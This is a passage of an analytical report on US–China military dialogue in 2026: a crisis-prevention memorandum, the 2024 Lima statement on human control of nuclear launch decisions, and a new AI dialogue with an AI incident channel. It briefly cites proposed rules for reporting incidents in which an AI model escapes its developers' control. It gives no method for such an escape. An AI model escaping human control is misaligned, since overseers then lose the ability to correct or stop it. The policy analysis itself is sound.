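The reporter had also asked about visits. A week earlier, on 6 November, Stephen Orlins, president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, had told a maritime forum in Sanya by video that Hegseth and Paparo might soon travel to China. Sputnik's *媒体：美防长与印太司令或很快访华* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, noted that Paparo's trip would be the first by the head of US forces in the Pacific since 2015. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing* (2026) linked the possible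 visits to an effort to make military dialogue more regular. Chen neither confirmed nor denied them. His remark about coordinating dialogues at different levels could refer equally to preparations for a visit or to his ministry's ordinary work.

### Slow drafting and the meeting in Shanghai

On 15 November, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) summarised a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements within the US administration were slowing negotiations on the memorandum. The two sides were trying to reach agreement before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

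If the sources were right, the United States was holding up the memorandum, despite having complained for years that China leaves its calls unanswered. This is plausible, since some US officials may doubt that Beijing would keep a promise to answer, or may worry that a text on "prevention" would give it a new argument against US patrols. But the claim rests on a single newspaper's sources, and people familiar with a negotiation often have an interest in blaming one party for its delay.

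Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit, and agreed to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Xi said communication between their teams should keep pace. At a three-way meeting with Russia that day, he called for "establishing crisis communication and prevention mechanisms", according to the Global Times. Its report of the day's meetings mentions no signing. Dong was visiting Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November, so the two defence ministers were evidently not planning to sign anything together in Shenzhen.

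Maritime officers, meanwhile, met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for their second working group of the year and their annual session. They assessed the year's compliance with the rules for encounters and discussed ways to improve safety and topics for 2027. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) described the exchange as "candid, pragmatic and constructive", the same adjectives the ministry had used for Dong's first call with Hegseth. It said the meeting was meant to implement the consensus of the two heads of state, whereas a year earlier Jiang Bin had credited the Hawaii session to a consensus between the defence ministers. The new account no longer credits Dong and Hegseth, though this may only be habit, since Chinese officials routinely invoke their leader.

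Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the Global Times that the two sides needed to refine their rules regularly because an unintended incident could have wider consequences. The rules cover how crews should behave when they meet, but do not limit how many ships either side sends or where. At the ministry's press conference on 26 November, a reporter asked Chen about more than 100 Chinese navy and coast guard vessels recently active in the western Pacific (transcribed in China Military Online's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026). US analysts had interpreted the deployment as an unannounced exercise in surrounding Taiwan. Chen replied that the PLA's training was entirely legitimate and objected to people playing it up.

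### The ministers and the visits in December 2026

At the same press conference, a reporter asked Chen whether China would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary, now that the two presidents had met. He again avoided the question. He said the two militaries were maintaining regular dialogue and their relations were stable overall. He added that China was willing to work with Washington on a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. He could not have said yes without committing Beijing to an invitation, or refused without damaging goodwill a week after the Shenzhen meeting.

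As of early December, neither government had announced the signing of the memorandum or a visit by Hegseth or Paparo. Dong was still minister on 26 November, when Chen described his European trip.

Hegseth was also still in office, but less securely. In August The Star's *Claims Hegseth ‘on verge of losing job’ raise questions* (2026) cited several sources who said Trump was losing patience with him over the stalled war in Iran. On 3 December Trump denied a Washington Post report that he had asked aides and allies about possible replacements, and said he was "very happy" with Hegseth's work, according to Xinhua's *Trump denies report he is considering replacing Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). On 10 November the House of Representatives had voted 211–204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee, stopping them for the time being. Democrats will control both chambers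 from January and have said they may try again.

That gives Beijing a reason to wait before inviting him. It is a weaker reason to delay the memorandum, because the presidents endorsed it and the two militaries could sign it at a lower level. A new secretary would inherit the text, but he might reopen the points his own administration had been arguing about.

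## AI and nuclear control: what became of the 2023–24 dialogue

If the two militaries sign the crisis memorandum, it will apply to crises between their forces. The two governments have discussed AI and the control of nuclear weapons in other talks. Diplomats handled both subjects under Biden, but trade negotiators have taken over AI under Trump.

### The talks and the statement that Trump inherited

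At their November 2023 summit near San Francisco, which also restored military contacts, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. The White House said the talks were meant to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". Days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two men would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such pledge.

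The two governments held one round of talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the US side, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

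The US officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese officials about US restrictions on China's technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement. That August, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and Wang Yi agreed in Beijing to hold a second round at a suitable time, but the round had not happened when Biden left office.

Arms control officials had begun separate nuclear talks in Washington in November 2023. Beijing suspended them in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan. Meanwhile, a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match a declaration by the United States, Britain and France that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

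China came close to doing so at Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese government's summary included the same point about nuclear weapons. The two governments publish quite different accounts of most meetings, so officials had probably negotiated the sentence beforehand.

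### What the Lima statement covers

The decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a longer process. Satellites and radars pick up what may be an attack, and analysts judge whether it is real. Advisers then give the leader options, each with its own targets. The leader chooses, and officers authenticate the order and pass it to the forces that carry it out.

The Lima statement covers only a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI to interpret early-warning data, advise commanders and select targets. Suppose the president has perhaps ten minutes to act on a program's high-confidence warning of incoming missiles and its ranking of three possible responses. He would still make the decision, but most of his information would come from the program, and he would have little time to question it. The Pentagon has judged that China is moving towards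 launching its missiles on warning of an attack, as the United States can already do, which would put Chinese leaders under the same pressure.

The United States had already accepted a broader rule. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to *informing* and executing a president's decision. About sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed similar wording at a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. China attended but did not endorse it. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted a sentence that covered only the decision itself, so the narrower wording may have been needed to get his agreement.

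The statement does not define human control or provide any way to verify it. Inspectors can count missile silos, but neither country would let foreigners examine the software in its nuclear command system. Even if one did, officers could change the software after the inspectors left.

There is a good case that the pledge is empty. Neither leader had shown any wish to give up the power to launch nuclear weapons, so the promise required no concession. It appeared only in the two governments' summaries of a meeting, and probably no one would find out if either country broke it.

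Supporters can reply that the statement was the first time the two countries' leaders had agreed on anything about AI and nuclear weapons, and that it came when Beijing had stopped discussing arms control. The statement would also be hard to reconcile with a system that launches automatically if an enemy kills the leadership, an idea the Soviet Union pursued during the Cold War. Most usefully, it gave officials an agreed sentence to start from. A US negotiator could ask what human control requires when a warning system uses AI, and a Chinese counterpart could not easily call the subject illegitimate.

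The statement restrains very little on its own. Its value depends on officials meeting to work out what it means, and they had no meeting scheduled when Trump took office.

### The Lima statement after January 2025

Neither Trump nor Xi is known to have repudiated the Lima statement, and US law is consistent with it. The defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

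But Trump focused on arsenals and testing rather than on the subject of the Lima statement, who decides to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 he said he wanted talks with Russia and China on reducing their arsenals, an idea the Chinese foreign ministry called neither reasonable nor realistic. Shortly before he met Xi in Busan that October, he announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. When reporters in Beijing asked about his claim that China was testing in secret, the foreign ministry replied that China kept to its testing moratorium and its policy of no first use.

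The United States and China also stayed out of a multilateral declaration on military AI, which 35 countries endorsed in February 2026 at a conference in A Coruña, Spain. Both governments attended the conference but declined to join. China had not endorsed the text from the previous conference, held in Seoul in 2024, but the United States had.

The closest thing to a reaffirmation came in November 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement about military AI in general. He did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks Reuters reported.

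### A new AI dialogue, under the trade talks

AI returned gradually to the leaders' agenda. China's account of the Busan meeting listed it among several areas with good prospects for cooperation. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their first summit of 2026, in Beijing in May, to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Former US officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument is more self-interested than the two governments' appeal to shared risk, and it may be easier to defend in Washington.

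The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, announced it on 24 September and called it the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not describe it as the second round that Sullivan and Wang had planned.

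Two days later, the governments published the results of Xi's state visit to Washington. AI is the seventh item on the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The military memorandum appears separately, below the numbered list.

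The American text is almost the same as China's list. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by" November, while Beijing said "in" November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. China's list calls it AI throughout, so either Xi did not agree to the new term or his officials did not feel bound to use it.

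The leaders differed more on the dialogue's purpose. At the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Trump said he was reluctant because he wanted to preserve the US lead. Asked on 28 September whether a bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva in 2024.

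The 2026 dialogue is therefore better described as a replacement for the Geneva talks than as a continuation. Different departments run it, and both governments said they were establishing it. It does have the same broad subject, and Guo still called it an "inter-governmental dialogue", the name Beijing had used in 2024.

The change of departments brings in Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who led the trade talks in 2025. They meet often and are closer to their presidents than the officials who went to Geneva. But the trade talks also cover tariffs and export controls, so a dispute over chips could easily disrupt the discussion of safety. The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

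### The AI incident channel

Some reports compared the AI incident channel to a nuclear hotline. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow linked two known offices, each able to reach its leader at once. By 17 November 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had explained who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

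The most detailed public description of what the channel might require is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It cites people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who wanted the two countries to agree on rules for reporting incidents in which a model escapes its developers' control: which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what information they must share. They also wanted consequences for a country that failed to report.

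Warnings through such a channel could come late, because a government may not learn for days that a private company has lost control of a model, and may then hesitate to tell a rival about a weakness in one of its leading firms. The defence telephone link does not face this problem, since both militaries know within minutes when two aircraft collide. The proposed deadlines and penalties address the hesitation, but governments would still depend on companies to tell them about incidents.

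The published wording also leaves unclear whether this channel or the military ones would handle an incident involving military AI. If an AI-guided drone attacked the wrong ship in the South China Sea, officials could treat it as an AI incident or as a military crisis. Presumably, the civilian officials responsible for the AI dialogue would handle the first, and the PLA and the Pentagon would handle the second. Officers who needed a quick answer would want to know in advance which channel to use.

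### Shenzhen, and whether the dialogue met in November

Bessent set out US plans for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also carried by ChinaTechNews.com. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

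The Chinese negotiators cited by Yuyuan Tantian had named three topics for November: the rules for reporting incidents, common definitions of serious AI risks, and a larger role for other countries in AI governance. None of these, and neither of Bessent's two topics, is specifically military or nuclear. Discussions of human judgment or serious risks could include decisions about weapons, but both governments were presenting the dialogue mainly as a discussion of civilian models.

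When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account presents this as Xi's proposal, includes no reply from Trump, and mentions neither military AI nor nuclear weapons. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that the two men still disagreed about international rules for AI.

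Bessent, who was in Shenzhen, gave a more ambitious account the next day. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He described this as one of the trip's main achievements and said competition between the two countries would not affect it.

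Bessent described the agreement in two ways that differ in scope. A rule about *any* military decision would cover a ship's defensive guns, which can be set to fire at incoming missiles automatically because a human would be too slow. He also said that no *major* military operation should begin without a human being involved, which would exempt such weapons but still cover a nuclear strike. The second version is more believable because the first would require both militaries to give up systems they value.

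If Xi did agree to the second version, it would extend the Lima statement's principle of human control from nuclear weapons to large conventional attacks. It would share that statement's weakness, since a human can be "involved" by approving whatever a program recommends. The claim of a joint agreement rests on one American official's interview. Xi's public words could refer to such an agreement or be a general remark about AI safety. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

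It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's article in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next session as scheduled for that month. Officials may have held it on the sidelines in Shenzhen, where Bessent was present, or postponed it. No public account names the officials who led a November session or gives its results. Bessent spoke for the dialogue on the American side, but the September texts did not name him or anyone else as its head.

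### The defence ministries' part

The Ministry of National Defense and the Pentagon have shown no public sign of discussing AI or nuclear control with each other. Their published accounts of the two ministers' contacts in 2025 mention neither AI nor nuclear weapons. In 2026 the presidents announced the AI talks, the Treasury and China's commerce ministry described them, and Bessent, not Hegseth, explained what had been agreed about military operations.

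In March 2026 the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticised the US armed forces' use of AI, warned against giving algorithms power over life and death, and said the world of the film *The Terminator* could one day become real. His criticism is consistent with the Lima statement and with China's long-standing argument at the United Nations that humans should keep control of weapons that use AI, but he did not offer to discuss the PLA's own use of the technology.

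One argument for keeping the defence ministries out of an AI dialogue is that Beijing has repeatedly cut off military talks over Taiwan, so a dialogue run by civilians might survive the next break. Civilian control would offer only limited protection, however, because diplomats ran the nuclear talks that Beijing suspended in 2024.

With defence officials left out, the dialogue falls to trade and technology officials, who do not know in detail how either military uses AI in its warning systems or targeting and have no authority to change it. The Pentagon could supply both the knowledge and the authority for the United States, but China's Ministry of National Defense could not do the same for China, whose nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission. A serious discussion of what the Lima statement requires would need officers whom the Commission had authorised to speak about its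 most secret systems.
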